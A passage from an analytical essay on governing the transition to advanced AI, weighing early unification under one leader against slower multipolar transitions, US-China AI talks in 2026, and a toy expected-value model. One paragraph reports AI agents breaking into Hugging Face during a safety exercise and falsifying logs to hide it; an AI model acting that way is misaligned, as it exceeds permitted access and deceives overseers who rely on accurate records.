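He also describes a danger in which powerful states can gain by striking first. Perfect policing inside each country would not address this danger. Addressing it would require global governance strong enough to restrain the states. A race to build decisive AI could be a danger of this kind, since each state might prefer that nobody race but fear being the only one to stop.

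Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he recognises that surveillance and global governance could support a tyranny. Christiano partly agrees with Bostrom's argument. He told Patel that controls on destructive technology would ultimately have to be international. He also said that his own approach of restricting one danger at a time wouldn't work for ever, though he thought it might work for a very long time. He suggested controlling AI itself if it created new dangers too quickly for this approach.

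The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. If dangerous technologies arrive separately and with warning, states can agree on narrow controls and keep most choices open, but they may regret not having built stronger controls if one arrives suddenly. They could reduce this risk by preparing parts of those stronger controls early, such as ways to inspect data centres, without giving anyone general power over states.

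### Who should be ahead

Supporters of a leading coalition worry more about who unites the world than about it happening early. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of China, partly because a comfortable lead would give them time to make AI safe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies limit its rivals' access to chips, gain a military advantage, and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it.

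By their standard, a good transition leaves decent governments in control. A coalition of democracies would probably do less harm with overwhelming power than a dictatorship. But its members can elect bad leaders, and those leaders might be able to use machines to stay in power. Countries outside the coalition would also have to trust it to treat them well once they could no longer resist.

Shulman gives a lead in AI a more limited role. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, he suggests that the best situation might be an international deal to control the pace of AI when it begins to automate its own development. The next best is a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two. A close race between companies is the worst. A lead helps only if the leader spends the extra time on safety, which a government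 that fears losing its lead may not do.

A lead in AI seems to affect diplomacy in two ways. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both could be right if the leading country feels safe enough to talk but the country behind won't accept limits that keep it there.

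An international project might avoid this by giving the followers a share. Hadshar and MacAskill discuss a precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat, which built a worldwide network of communications satellites, began in 1964 with 11 countries, and the United States at first held about 61% of the votes. Many more countries joined, and under an agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40%.

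The United States accepted less control over Intelsat in return for a larger network. But the Soviet Union set up its own satellite organisation instead of joining, so Intelsat is better evidence that a leader will share control with its friends than that it will share control with its main rival. An international AI project without China would still look to China like a rival coalition. The stakes were also lower for Intelsat than they would be with advanced AI, because a member that fell behind in satellites might have lost money but didn't have to fear conquest.

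### How fast governments moved in 2026

Most of these proposals depend on rivals reaching agreements in time. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI under the current American administration during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

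Recent incidents had shown why the United States and China might need a communication channel. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, warned that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would convince the other that it hadn't ordered an attack.

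The two governments still had to decide what counted as an incident, how quickly to report it and who would answer the call. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, expected the November talks to cover what counted as a major risk, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wanted the talks to go further and cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

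The US and China confirmed the next exchange for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether they met that day. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen earlier that month, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that this agreement didn't appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

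Ordinary military talks also continued, with officials meeting in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was making slow progress, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

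This isn't especially slow by historical standards. After the Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree on a hotline and another two to start using it. But a hotline is one of the easiest things for rivals to agree on, because it doesn't limit what either can build.

They are much further from limiting AI itself. Chan told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation". US Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but her proposal would need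 support in both countries to end their race.

Shulman opposed an early pause because he thought a few extra months could matter far more later, when AI was automating its own research, and that an early voluntary pause would help the companies and countries that ignored it. But if rivals need ten months to set up a hotline, they won't negotiate a treaty during a two-month emergency. So even people who want to pause late should want governments to negotiate the terms and test the inspections early.

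### Two beliefs that change the verdict

How much it matters who leads the transition depends partly on whether people's values would converge anyway. If nearly everyone would reach similar views after enough reflection, a world under one leader might end up much like a world under many, provided the leader kept reflecting. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such convergence will happen, because people might reach different moral views, or agree about what is right and still not want to do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargains between groups that want different things.

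If one group cares mainly about preserving nature on Earth and another about settling distant stars, each could get most of what it wants by leaving the rest to the other. But a group with no power has nothing to trade, so such trades depend on many groups having a share of power. Groups could also use threats to get their way, which might make everyone worse off.

How a transition should be judged also depends on whether early arrangements last, as Finnveden and MacAskill think they might. The quality of the first arrangement matters much more if they do. Otherwise, later generations can correct a bad beginning, so avoiding catastrophe matters most.

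A simple formula shows how the two beliefs interact:

V = (1 − x) × [L × q + (1 − L) × c]

Here V is the expected value of a transition, on a scale from 0 to 1, and x is the chance that it ends in catastrophe, which has a value of 0. L is the chance that the early arrangement locks in, q is how good that arrangement is, and c is how good the future becomes if the arrangement doesn't lock in.

The numbers in the table are invented. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if one leader unites the world early and 20% in a slower transition with many parties. The leader's arrangement is worth 0.8 if values converge and 0.3 if they don't, while the shared arrangement is worth 0.85 if they converge and 0.6 if they don't. An open future is worth 0.9 if values converge and 0.5 if they don't. The chance of lock-in is 90% where it is likely and 10% where it is unlikely.

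| | One leader unites the world | Slower transition with many parties |
|---|---|---|
| Values converge, lock-in unlikely | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Values converge, lock-in likely | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Values don't converge, lock-in unlikely | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Values don't converge, lock-in likely | 0.29 | 0.47 |

The leader does better in three of the four cases, but the shared transition is better in the last by a much larger margin. If all four cases are equally likely, the two transitions come out almost equal, at about 0.56 and 0.57. The leader's advantage depends entirely on the assumption that early unity is safer. If both transitions had a 20% chance of catastrophe, the shared one would be better in every case, though only just in the first. An attempt to gain a decisive lead could provoke a preventive war, so supporters of this route have to show that it would be safer.

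The formula also raises a problem for Christiano, who wants to keep choices open. In the last row, reducing the chance of lock-in from 90% to 50% would lower the value of the shared transition from 0.47 to 0.44, because the parties' agreement is worth 0.6 and the open future only 0.5. The open future may be worth less because competition slowly destroys what the parties value. Keeping choices open gives people more time to deliberate, but this is useful only if they can act on what they decide.

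Bostrom's hypothesis could also change the verdict, because it implies that the danger of a slow transition under weak global governance may be much higher than 20%. In the last row, early unity under one leader is the better choice only if that danger exceeds about 51%.
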